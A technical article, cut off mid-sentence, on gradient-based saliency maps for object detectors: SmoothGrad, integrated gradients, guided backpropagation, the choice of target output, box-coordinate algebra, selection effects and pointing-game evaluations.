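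Smoothing doesn't remove the insensitivity to class, for the same reason. In the earlier example with two class scores, moderate noise leaves both hidden units active, so the guided maps for the two classes still look identical after scaling. Smoothing may even make the problem harder to notice, because if each guided map partly reconstructs its own noisy image, averaging cancels the noise and leaves a cleaner reconstruction. Smilkov and colleagues found that smoothing made guided maps more coherent, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. In a detector without ReLUs, common software falls back on the plain gradient, so "smoothed guided backpropagation" is just SmoothGrad.

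### Simple maps and faithful maps

SmoothGrad explains the blurred function f_σ, which is a surrogate for the real network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to measure what the substitution costs. They define the explanation gap between a network f and a surrogate f̃ as the squared difference between their gradients, accumulated over the data:

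G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

This gap is hard to compute because most explanation methods never construct their surrogate explicitly. The paper instead estimates it from how speckled the maps are. It measures speckle by a map's expected frequency, which is the average of the map's spatial frequencies weighted by their strength. Speckled maps have a higher expected frequency than maps with broad patches. The estimated gap is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of a method's map and that of the plain gradient map.

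The measurements cover 1,000 images per network. Two of the networks are small convolutional classifiers, trained on a subset of ImageNet called Imagenette, which differ only in their activation function. One uses ReLU and the other uses SoftPlus, a version of ReLU with a rounded corner. The third is a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each cell gives the expected frequency, multiplied by 10,000, followed by the estimated gap:

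| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, SoftPlus | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390; 0 | 0.202; 0 | 0.263; 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286; 0.104 | 0.196; 0.005 | 0.247; 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396; 0.007 | 0.205; 0.003 | 0.253; 0.010 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300; 0.090 | 0.202; 0 | 0.294; 0.031 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% in the small ReLU network but by only 6% in ResNet-50. Changing the activation function had a larger effect than any explanation method. With SoftPlus, the plain gradient map was about half as complex, even without a surrogate. This supports the view that speckle partly reflects the function the network has learned. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training the Imagenette networks at 60% accuracy to make the comparison fair, but when they removed that limit, the smoother networks ended up less accurate.

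Many detectors now use SiLU, which is also smooth, but the evidence that smooth activation functions make gradient maps less speckled is mixed. In a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, replacing ReLU with the smooth function GELU slightly raised the expected frequency of the plain gradient, from 0.239 to 0.248. Batch normalisation, a standard component of convolutional detectors that rescales the values between layers, made the maps considerably more speckled. Training on noisy images had a negligible effect, although Smilkov and colleagues thought it made maps visibly sharper.

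The estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. It compares one number per map, and that number doesn't change when the pattern shifts or rotates, which the paper counts as an advantage. Rotating a gradient map by 180 degrees would move every highlight to the opposite side of the image and leave the estimated gap at zero. In the small ReLU network, guided backpropagation has a smaller gap than SmoothGrad, even though experiments on other classifiers show that guided maps barely depend on the class. The definition also makes the plain gradient perfectly faithful, which is right for sensitivity but not for predicting what would happen if a pixel were removed. Still, the measurements show that SmoothGrad's cleaner-looking maps depart from the network's own gradient, by an amount that varies greatly between networks.

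### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to explain how much each pixel contributed to the output, compared with a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any object. They suggest a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the result by the change in each pixel:

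IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output being explained. For a detector, F must be defined even for the black image, where the detector finds nothing. The logit of a fixed anchor meets this requirement. Software approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 steps.

Integrated gradients recovers the contributions that the plain gradient misses in 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). With both pixels at 0.8 and a black baseline, the gradient with respect to each pixel is 1 for the first 62.5% of the path, until a + b reaches 1, and 0 after that. Each pixel therefore scores 0.8 · 0.625 = 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

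This property, called completeness, holds in general:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

By the chain rule, the change in F at each step along the path is the sum over all pixels of the gradient times the change in the pixel. Adding up the steps gives the total change in F, so the integrated gradients scores should sum to that total. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and using more steps if it is off by more than a few per cent. SmoothGrad scores can't be checked this way because they are slopes, which need not add up to any particular total.

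Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each input 0.5. It switches inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averages the resulting changes over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They argue for the straight path because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later work derived integrated gradients from other sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that each derivation fixes the type of method and the path in advance, so none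 makes the method free of assumptions.

### How the photograph gets into the map

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) can make a map look like the photograph regardless of what the network computes. Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog and F is the average brightness of the image. The gradient of F is the same for every pixel, so the plain gradient map is blank. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each pixel a score proportional to its brightness, so the map is a copy of the photograph, with the dog's eyes and fur visible. With a white baseline, the map is a photographic negative. Both maps satisfy completeness and correctly show each pixel's contribution to brightness, but a viewer could easily mistake either for evidence that F responds to dogs.

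Smilkov and colleagues describe two consequences of multiplying by the input. A sharp edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. And if zero means black, black pixels always score zero, so the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. With a different baseline, pixels of the baseline's colour score zero instead. Many networks rescale their input so that zero stands for the average colour, and a baseline of zeros then hides pixels close to that average.

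Leaving out the input-minus-baseline factor removes the copy of the photograph from the scores, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness. The way the scores are displayed can add another copy. In their ImageNet examples, Sundararajan and colleagues used the scores to scale the brightness of the photograph's own pixels, so the display adds the photograph's details to those already in the scores.

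### What a complete attribution leaves open

Apart from the display problem, a contribution measured from a black image is a poor guide to how the model behaves near the real image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a function is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own part. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, are both complete and linear.

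Three functions of a single pixel x show why: |x − 0.25|, −|x − 0.25| and the constant 0. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Near 0.5, the first function rises, the second falls and the third is flat, so the plain gradient gives 1, −1 and 0. SmoothGrad with little noise gives nearly the same values. Integrated gradients gives all three a score of zero, because each function has the same value at 0.5 as at 0 and completeness requires the score to equal the difference.

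The theorem generalises this example to any two ways the output might respond to a pixel near its current value, such as rising and falling. Any score can come from a network of either kind, because the function can bend freely between the current value and the baseline. No rule that uses only the score can therefore tell the two kinds apart better than a coin toss in the worst case. The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the range of pixel values in question, as a black baseline does for most pixels. It also requires the family of possible networks to be rich enough to include these bends, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

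The theorem does not cover SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad is not complete and has no distant baseline, although Agarwal and colleagues prove that it is linear. This does not guarantee that SmoothGrad works, so the experiments are more informative here. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores predict which direction of change raises the output, and whether the output is sensitive to an input at all. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance, while integrated gradients and SHAP mostly did not. On the three sets of small images, every method was close to chance.

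The image result counts against all these methods, but it has limits. None of the networks was a detector. The tests changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, whereas people usually look for regions in a saliency map. As the paper defines it, SmoothGrad's noise had a variance of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 32% of that range, well above the level that Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

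A related proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete all at once. Neighbouring pixels are nearly always correlated, so two detectors trained in the same way may rank the pixels of a dog's head differently without either map being wrong about its own network.

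Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then testing it by running the network on altered inputs. In their example, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the network's output changes no faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, at least 90% of the time and without false alarms, whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this kind of guarantee is impractical for a whole photograph.

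## Which detector output is explained

A gradient map explains only one number. For a classifier, choosing a class is usually enough to specify that number, but for a detector one must also choose a box and a property of that box. SSD, for example, computes more than 200,000 numbers per image. For a single dog, the target score could be the "dog" logit, the probability derived from it, the position of the box's left edge or the length of its diagonal. Each target has its own map, so the caption "saliency map for the dog" does not specify what the colours measure.

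### Class scores and objectness

RetinaNet passes each class logit through its own sigmoid, so the maps for the logit and the probability differ only in scale. SSD and Faster R-CNN use softmax instead, which makes the probabilities of all classes, including "background", add up to 1. If z_k is the logit of class k and p_k its probability, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

∇p_k = p_k · (∇z_k − Σⱼ p_j ∇z_j)

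The sum in the second formula is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. It can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose a box has a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", with almost nothing left for other classes. Brightening a fur pixel raises both logits by 2 per unit, while brightening a muzzle pixel raises "dog" by 1 and lowers "cat" by 1. In the map of the dog logit, the fur pixel has a value of 2 and the muzzle pixel 1. In the map of the dog probability, the fur pixel has a value of 0 and the muzzle pixel 0.48.

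The logit map shows what raises the dog score, while the probability map shows what raises that score relative to the other classes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so two detectors could return identical detections for every image and still have different logit maps. The difference between the cat and dog logits is a more direct target than either logit alone for explaining why a detector preferred "cat" to "dog", because anything that affects both equally cancels in its gradient.

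Researchers have not settled on which detector output to differentiate. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the logit in DExT. Petsiuk and colleagues used the class probability when they compared D-RISE with plain gradients and Grad-CAM, and they judged the gradient-based maps poor. That result may not hold for gradients of a logit or a box coordinate.

Some detectors, such as YOLOv3, also predict objectness for each box and multiply it by the class probability to rank detections. For an objectness O and a class probability p, the gradient of the product is

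∇(O · p) = p∇O + O∇p

With O = 0.3 and p = 0.95, the objectness gradient has about three times the weight of the class gradient. A map of the product may therefore mostly show what makes the region look like an object of any kind. Separate maps for O and p avoid this confusion.

### Five maps per detection

DExT makes five maps for a detection, one for the class and one for each of the four box coordinates. The user picks a detector, an image and one of the resulting detections. DExT finds the output box behind that detection and computes a map for the logit of its most probable class. The other four maps are for x_min, y_min, x_max and y_max, the positions of the box's left, top, right and bottom edges. The available methods are guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each.

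DExT converts the network's box offsets to image coordinates before it computes the gradient, so a map labelled "left edge" explains the position of that edge. Without this step, the map would explain a shift of the box's centre or a change in the logarithm of its width. DExT also divides the coordinates by the size of the image, which only rescales each map.

An image with ten detections yields 50 maps. To show them all in one picture, DExT reduces each map to a simple shape in the colour of the detection's box. The shape can be an ellipse fitted to the spread of the salient pixels, a set of contour lines, clusters found by a density-based algorithm, or convex polygons drawn around those clusters. A polygon is easy to match to a box but doesn't show how saliency varies within the polygon.

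The choice of target also depends on the error under study. If the detector calls a dog a cat, DExT can differentiate either the "cat" logit or the "dog" logit. If the label is right but the box is poor, the maps for the box coordinates are more relevant. In one example, EfficientDet-D0 draws a box that cuts off a cat's tail and has an IoU of 0.69 with the correct box. The map for the bottom edge highlights the end of the tail, and Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that features of a nearby monitor made the detector miss it. The map supports only the weaker claim that small changes near the end of the tail would move the bottom edge. Testing whether the monitor caused the error would require removing it from the photograph and running the detector again.

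### How position and size mix in the edges

Converting offsets to edges makes a coordinate map easier to name but harder to interpret. Let x_a be the centre of an anchor and w_a its width, both in pixels. The network outputs t_x, which shifts the centre, and t_w, which changes the width:

centre = x_a + w_a t_x

width = w_a exp(t_w)

The left edge is half a width to the left of the centre, and the right edge half a width to the right:

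x_min = x_a + w_a t_x − (w_a/2) exp(t_w)

x_max = x_a + w_a t_x + (w_a/2) exp(t_w)

The anchor is constant, so only t_x and t_w depend on the pixels. For an anchor 100 pixels wide and t_w = 0, the gradients are

∇x_min = 100∇t_x − 50∇t_w

∇x_max = 100∇t_x + 50∇t_w

The two maps combine the same two gradients and differ only in one sign. At a pixel where the shift term 100∇t_x is much larger than the width term 50∇t_w, both edges have nearly the same gradient. Where the width term is much larger, the gradients have nearly the same size and opposite signs, and a map of absolute values hides the signs. The maps differ clearly only where the two terms are similar in size, as at pixel C:

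| Pixel | ∇t_x | ∇t_w | Left edge | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.020 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.005 | −0.010 | 1.0 | 0 |

Pixel C affects only the left edge because its two terms cancel at the right edge. A detector can have distinct left and right maps only if it has learned to balance two separate outputs in this way. It may instead respond to most pixels by moving or resizing the whole box, so similar maps for opposite edges don't prove that the saliency method has failed.

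*Source code for detectron2.modeling.box_regression*, from Facebook's detection library Detectron2, implements these formulas with two additions. It divides each raw output by a fixed constant, which changes how much that output contributes to an edge. It also caps t_w at log(1000/16), about 4.1, and above the cap the width term has no gradient. The same file contains the scheme of FCOS, a detector without anchors, which predicts the distance from a grid point to each edge separately. Each edge therefore depends on its own output, but the saliency maps for different edges may still look alike because the outputs use the same feature maps.

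The sign of a coordinate gradient also means different things for different edges. A positive gradient for x_min moves the left edge to the right and shrinks the box, while a positive gradient for x_max enlarges it. *ODAM* (2023), a gradient-based method for explaining individual detections, separates the two directions. Features that shrink the box tend to lie further inside the object than those that extend it.

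### One number for the whole box

Four coordinate maps can be too many to inspect, so some researchers turn the box into a single number first. Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, tried the length of the box's diagonal and the diagonal's slope. For a box of width w and height h, the diagonal is D = √(w² + h²) and the slope is s = h/w, up to sign. Their gradients are

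∇D = (w∇w + h∇h) / D

∇s = (∇h − s∇w) / w

For a box 40 pixels wide and 30 high, the gradient of the diagonal, ∇D, is 0.8∇w + 0.6∇h, and the gradient of the slope, ∇s, is proportional to ∇h − 0.75∇w. A pixel that increases both width and height has a large effect on the diagonal but may have none on the slope. The diagonal and slope stay the same when the box moves without changing size, so neither map can explain the box's position.

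Nogueira and colleagues compared the two targets on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, by computing Grad-CAM maps for Faster R-CNN. They used the pointing game, here the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel lies inside the predicted box:

| Backbone | Diagonal | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.388 | 0.217 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.380 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-101, trained only to predict boxes | 0.439 | 0.154 |

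They conclude that the diagonal describes a detection better. Another explanation is that the subtraction in ∇s may cancel the strongest signals from the object and leave noise. A correct map of the slope could also highlight pixels outside the box, and a low score would then not mean that the map is wrong. The table shows that the choice of target can change a result by a factor of almost four with the same network and saliency method.

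Nogueira and colleagues found that maps of these two numbers were often vague, so they also compared the predicted box with a shifted or rescaled copy of it. They computed the gradient of the smooth L1 loss, a standard measure of the difference between two boxes' coordinates. With the copy held fixed, this gradient is again a mixture of coordinate gradients. If the copy lies to the right of the prediction, the gradient is proportional to ∇x_min + ∇x_max and concerns the box's horizontal position. If the copy is wider by the same amount on both sides, the gradient is proportional to ∇x_min − ∇x_max and concerns the width. The choice of copy therefore determines which property of the box the map explains.

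The IoU between the original box and the new one covers all four coordinates, and it works as a target for methods that alter the image and measure the result. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) uses it this way. But the original box has an IoU of 1 with itself, and moving any edge in either direction lowers the IoU. The function has a corner at this peak, so it has no gradient there. For the gradient-based methods in its comparison, the same paper first computes a map for each coordinate.

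### Paths missing from the gradient

Even with a clearly defined target, the software may not compute its full gradient. In a two-stage detector, the formula for the left edge uses the proposal's centre and width instead of an anchor's, and these depend on the image as well. If the proposal has width w_p and the second stage predicts offsets of zero, the full gradient of the final left edge is

∇x_min = ∇(left edge of the proposal) + w_p∇t_x − (w_p/2)∇t_w

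Common software treats the proposal as a constant, which removes the first term. It also removes part of the other two, because moving the proposal changes which features the second stage receives. An early version of Facebook's Detectron2 proposal code turns off gradient recording while the network forms its proposals, and a comment in the code describes the result as approximate. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.modeling.roi_heads.fast_rcnn*, which covers the second stage, raises an error during training if a proposal carries a gradient. Debian's *rpn.py*, an archived copy from Torchvision 0.21, shows that the Torchvision library also treats the proposal as a constant.

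These libraries made the simplification for training, and saliency methods inherit it. Its effect on a map can be small. Suppose a change to one pixel moves the proposal 5 pixels to the right, and the second stage corrects 4 of them. The final edge moves by 1 pixel, and the map omits only that movement. If the second stage corrected less of the shift, the map would omit more. Changing the pixel and rerunning the whole detector would measure the omitted movement.

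Selection steps also remove gradient paths. By default, Detectron2's RetinaNet considers only anchors with a score above 0.05, keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates, removes duplicates at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and returns at most 100 detections. As in SSD, the gradient does not reflect how these steps choose between boxes.

A small change to the image can move a reported box coordinate more by changing which anchor scores highest than by shifting that anchor's box. Suppose two anchors fit the same dog, with scores of 0.81 and 0.80 and left edges at 40 and 50 pixels. If a slight change to the image reverses their order, the reported edge jumps by 10 pixels. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump because it describes only how the current winner's edge would move.

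Detectron2 also clips boxes to the image borders. If a person stands partly out of frame and the network predicts a left edge at −3, Detectron2 changes it to 0. The gradient of the clipped coordinate is then zero at every pixel, so the map is blank even though the network's unclipped prediction still depends on the image.

### Following a detection through noise

SmoothGrad needs the same target score in every noisy copy of the image, but noise can move a detection, delete it or change which anchor is selected. The two implementations of ODSmoothGrad, Gwon and Howell's tool, handle the target differently.

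The implementation for RetinaNet works directly with anchors. It selects those whose class score exceeds a threshold and runs a backward pass from the class logit and from each of the four box coordinates, which gives five maps per anchor. It can also explain classes other than the predicted one. The drawback is that the code depends on how RetinaNet organises its anchors.

The more general implementation starts from the final detections that Detectron2 returns, so it also works with Faster R-CNN. It matches detections across the 20 noisy copies if their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.7, and averages the maps for each matched detection. Gwon and Howell found these maps clearer than those from a single pass of the RetinaNet version. The two versions differ in both target and smoothing, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

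Starting from the final detections also changes the class target. Faster R-CNN in Detectron2 returns softmax probabilities, whose gradients shrink as the detector becomes more confident. With two classes, the probability's gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 when the logits are equal and 0.0066 when they differ by 5, so SmoothGrad can give a noisy copy of the image with equal logits 38 times the weight of a copy whose logits differ by 5.

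SmoothGrad can be interpreted as the gradient of a blurred function only if the original function is continuous, so the jumps caused by duplicate removal undermine this interpretation. Suppose the reported left edge depends only on one pixel, and is 40 if that pixel is darker than some threshold and 50 if it is brighter. The gradient is zero in every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad gives zero. But the average edge over the copies rises as the pixel gets brighter. With σ = 0.05 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the slope of this average at the threshold is about 80.

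Matching by IoU keeps only some of the copies. A box 100 pixels wide can move sideways by about 17 pixels before its IoU with the original falls below 0.7, but a box 20 pixels wide can move only 3.5, so small objects lose copies more easily. Gwon and Howell do not say whether a copy without a match is left out or counted as a blank map. The choice changes the result only by a scale factor, which disappears when software rescales the map's values. Either way, the map contains no information from the copies in which noise disrupted the detection most.

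This selection also biases the noise. In the full set of copies, the noise at each pixel averages zero. If darkening the dog's eyes tends to delete the detection, the copies that keep it will have slightly brighter eyes on average, and the map will describe the detector's behavior around that altered image. Gwon and Howell restricted their validation to detections with a class score above 0.9, which are probably the least likely to disappear. Reporting how many of the 20 copies matched would show where the problem is serious.

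In a one-stage detector, following one anchor by its position in the output avoids the selection. Every noisy copy then contributes to the average, and the anchor's logit is a continuous function of the image, so the blurred-function interpretation holds. The map explains that anchor rather than the reported detection, which may come from a neighbouring anchor in some copies. Proposals in a two-stage detector have no such fixed position. Detectron2 accepts precomputed proposals, so a user could supply the same box for every copy, but the map would then explain only the second stage.

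### Objects the detector missed

If a detector misses a motorcycle, its results contain no motorcycle to explain. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods cannot handle this case because "there's no starting point to propagate from". D-RISE can handle it because the user can draw a box and name a class as the target, instead of using one of the detector's results.

Padmanabhan and colleagues nevertheless produce gradient-based maps for missed objects by differentiating the class score of the output box closest to the real object. This is possible because a one-stage detector computes scores for every anchor, including those it later discards. In one of their examples, the box closest to a motorcycle had a motorcycle score of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. In another, SSD labelled the box closest to a person as background, and "person" had the second-highest score. Petsiuk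 and colleagues' objection therefore applies only to the final list of detections, not to the network's raw outputs.

When a detector misses an object, a saliency map could start from any of thousands of candidate boxes. The box closest to the object may score 0.13 while another, with slightly less overlap, scores 0.4. The closest box shows how the detector treated that location, and the highest-scoring one shows how near it came to finding the object. Neither box necessarily explains the miss. For example, a box may have scored 0.8 for the motorcycle but been deleted by duplicate removal because it overlapped another motorcycle's box. Its class logit was high enough, so a map of that logit would explain why the detector recognized the motorcycle before the box was deleted.

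If a two-stage detector has no proposal near the object, the second stage never computes a class score there. The user could start the gradient from the first stage's objectness score for the nearest anchor, which would help explain why no proposal appeared. The user could instead supply a proposal around the object to see how the second stage would have classified it.

Such a map is also easy to overinterpret. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that it clearly highlights the motorcycle's tank and throttle, and attribute the missed detection to insufficient evidence. The low score already shows that the detector lacked confidence. The map also shows that changes to the tank and throttle would affect the score, but it can't show whether the detector treated them as parts of a motorcycle.

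### Object queries

In detection transformers, the natural target to explain is an output of a particular object query. Queries exchange information inside the network, and the gradient of one query's logit includes the effect of that exchange. The gradient can therefore capture some of the competition between boxes that it misses in SSD or RetinaNet, although it still excludes the effect of a final confidence threshold.

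*Deformable DETR* (2020), which describes a variant of the original detection transformer, contains an early example of such maps. It computes gradients for five outputs: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, the box's width and height, and the class score. Each map shows the length of the gradient vector at every pixel, which discards the sign. The horizontal position and the width both respond to the object's left and right boundaries.

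That result fits the box algebra. A box with centre c_x and width w has its left edge at c_x − w/2, so the gradient of the left edge is ∇c_x − ½∇w. If the object's right boundary moves outwards by 2 pixels, the centre should move by 1 and the width should grow by 2, which leaves the left edge in place. A map for the left edge excludes the right boundary only if the network's centre and half-width responses to that boundary cancel. Centre and width maps don't depend on this cancellation, but they can't separate the two sides.

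A query also has no fixed location, unlike an anchor. When noise changes the image, a different query may detect the dog, and averaging the maps of one query could then mix the dog with another object or with empty background. Matching by box would keep the maps on the dog but would again require selecting copies, as in ODSmoothGrad. For a missed object, the closest query's box may be far away, because transformers have far fewer queries than SSD has anchors.

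DExT leaves transformers to future work, so its comparisons do not cover these problems. Since then, *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* has evaluated box explanations on 1,000 detections by the original detection transformer, and *EIVE* (2026) has developed explanations of individual detections specifically for transformer detectors.

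## Where the maps fall and what people see in them

After choosing a target score, most users lay the map over the photograph and look at what it highlights. Padmanabhan and colleagues did this for a detected person in their sanity-check paper, using smoothed guided backpropagation. The map for the class "person" highlighted the hands, eyes and face. They reported the same parts for the map of the box's left edge, although a face rarely marks the left edge of a person. The highlights therefore don't establish that the detector recognises people by these parts. The detector may use the face to estimate how far the body extends, or the class and box outputs may share most of their features. The method may also favour fine, high-contrast detail whatever the target.

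Some independent evidence supports the importance of the head. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped, aligned and averaged the D-RISE maps of every detection in each COCO class. For people, the upper body mattered most on average, while for giraffes the saliency covered the whole animal. These averages don't depend on gradients, but they are too coarse to single out the eyes.

### Box edges, backbones and training

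In an example with a cat, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that EfficientDet-D0's maps for the four box coordinates each highlighted an area near the matching side of the box. They report this only for "certain scenarios". Faster R-CNN's maps of the same cat showed a checkerboard pattern instead.

Other maps extended to neighbouring objects. When EfficientDet-D0 drew a box around one of several chairs, its coordinate maps also covered the nearby chairs, and Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the detector was treating them all as one object. When the detector missed a couch with a cat on it, the map for "couch" highlighted both. The researchers suggested that the cat hid too much of the couch, but the highlighted cat would fit equally well with a detector that uses cats as evidence for couches.

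The maps also depend on the detector's backbone. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained SSD with six different backbones to find marine debris in sonar images. For a detected wall, ResNet20's class map showed a thick continuous band along the wall, MobileNet's showed thin horizontal lines, and VGG16's highlighted pixels on other objects. For a chain, only VGG16's maps for the top and bottom edges of the box highlighted the upper and lower halves of the chain. The patterns were consistent across ten randomly chosen images.

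Whether a coordinate map matches its side of the box therefore depends on the network as well as the saliency method. The backbone may not be the only cause, though, because the VGG16 version used images of 300 by 300 pixels, while the others used 96 by 96, and it was also the most accurate of the six.

They also tracked how the guided maps of SSD with ResNet20 changed during training. An untrained detector reports no detections, so they computed the maps for the output box that would later detect the object. For a chain, the map started out scattered and gradually concentrated along the chain. For a small hook, the map changed much less between the start and end of training. A map that falls on the hook is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what hooks look like.

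### Dividing objects into thirds

Gwon and Howell measured whether coordinate maps fall on the correct side of an object. They used high-confidence detections from RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on a random set of COCO classes. The test has four steps:

1. Blur the saliency map slightly and keep only the pixels above 32% of its maximum.
2. Divide the annotated outline of the object into thirds, from left to right for the left and right edges and from top to bottom for the other two.
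3. Calculate what share of the kept pixels lies in the matching outer third, such as the left third for the left edge.
4. Calculate the share in the middle third for comparison.

They report a "significant overlap" with the matching thirds and show the results as distributions, without summary numbers. They attribute some of the low scores to inaccurate outlines and others to features that do not belong to the detected object.

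The test needs an edge-filter baseline, which it lacks, because a filter that doesn't use the detector can still produce a map concentrated near an object's edges. Suppose a filter traces the outline of a square object whose sides are three units long. The left third contains the whole left side and a third of the top and bottom sides, which is 5 of the outline's 12 units, or 42%. The middle third contains only 2 units, or 17%. By symmetry, the same difference appears for the other three edges, even though the filter produces the same map for all four.

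Comparing opposite thirds would show that the filter isn't specific to one edge, because it puts 42% of its pixels in each of the two. A map that responds specifically to the left edge should have more of its pixels in the left third than in the right. Gwon and Howell's maps may well show this difference, but their test doesn't measure it.

### The pointing game

Two studies used the pointing game, which checks only a map's highest-scoring pixel, to compare gradient-based maps with D-RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues scored all of YOLOv3's detections on the COCO validation images, once against boxes and once against the objects' outlines. Nogueira and colleagues used Faster R-CNN on the KITTI driving scenes and scored against boxes only:

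| Detector and dataset | Method | Hits, box | Hits, outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | D-RISE | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | Grad-CAM | 0.44 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | D-RISE | 0.75 | – |

An object's outline lies inside its box, so the difference between the two columns is the share of maps whose peak falls in the box but misses the object. That share is 21% for the plain gradient and 12% for D-RISE. A single pixel also summarizes a speckled map poorly, because one noisy value can determine the result. D-RISE builds its maps from large, soft-edged masks, so its peaks are broader.

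The methods in the COCO comparison also differ in what they explain, because only the D-RISE maps account for the box as well as the class. In the KITTI study, guided backpropagation explained the length of the box's diagonal and scored about as well as D-RISE. The choice of target may be part of the reason, but the two studies also differ in detector, dataset and backward rule.

Scores from different datasets are not comparable either. D-RISE scored 0.97 on COCO but only 0.75 on KITTI, where an image contains about seven objects on average. Smaller objects are harder to hit, and the average KITTI object covers about 9,100 pixels, a quarter of the average in Pascal VOC, another common dataset.

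Guided backpropagation had the highest score on KITTI, but Nogueira and colleagues still preferred D-RISE. They found the guided maps hard to read because the highlights were isolated pixels scattered around the object instead of coherent regions. The two judgements are compatible because a map with its brightest pixel on a car scores the same whether the rest of its saliency covers the car neatly or spreads over the road.

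The KITTI study also includes "Smooth Grad", which averages Grad-CAM maps over 25 noisy copies of the image. It reduced the highlighted area but succeeded only where the original Grad-CAM map was already reasonably well placed. These results are weak evidence about how SmoothGrad performs on pixel gradients or guided backpropagation.

### The centre of the box

Simply marking the centre of the predicted box, without using the network's gradients, would beat every score in the table's box column. If the game counts hits against the predicted box, this much simpler method scores 1.00 by definition.

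Pointing to the centre of the predicted box does almost as well against the annotated box. If that centre lay outside the annotated box, the annotated box could cover at most half of the predicted one, so their IoU could not exceed 0.5. Every detection with an IoU above 0.5 is therefore a hit. Against object outlines, this method would fail for a doughnut, whose centre is a hole, but would succeed for most compact objects.

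Marking an object's centre doesn't explain how the detector found the object. The detector has already reported the object's position, so a high score in the pointing game isn't evidence that a map explains the detection. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the game assumes the detector uses only the object itself, so a low score doesn't prove that a map is wrong either.

Some recent methods use the bounding box to calculate the map. *Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026) explains detections of seals and penguins in drone images by hiding small patches of the image and estimating how much each patch matters to the detections. It then multiplies this estimate by the fraction of the patch inside the box, and by a weight that falls from 1 at the box's centre to 0.22 at its corners. A patch entirely outside the box therefore gets zero, however much the detector depends on it.

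For seals that both Det-LIME and LIME, the method it extends, explained, the peak fell inside the true box in 96% of Det-LIME's maps and 25% of LIME's. Zhou and colleagues tested the whole procedure but not its individual steps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weighting. Applying the same weighting to random importance values would give a useful baseline.

### One object or every similar object

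In a crowd, a saliency map needs to distinguish one person from the next, and Grad-CAM often fails to do this. Petsiuk and colleagues explain that in YOLOv3, Grad-CAM amounts to displaying a single feature map from the output. Such a feature map might hold the "person" scores for one anchor shape at every position in the grid. The target is the score in one cell, so its gradient is 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the grid and multiplies the whole feature map by the average. This discards the target's location, so the saliency map highlights everyone with a high "person" score in that feature map.

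*ODAM*, by Chenyang Zhao and Antoni Chan, keeps a separate weight for each position. If A_ijk is the value of feature map k at position (i, j) and Y is the target score, the two methods compute

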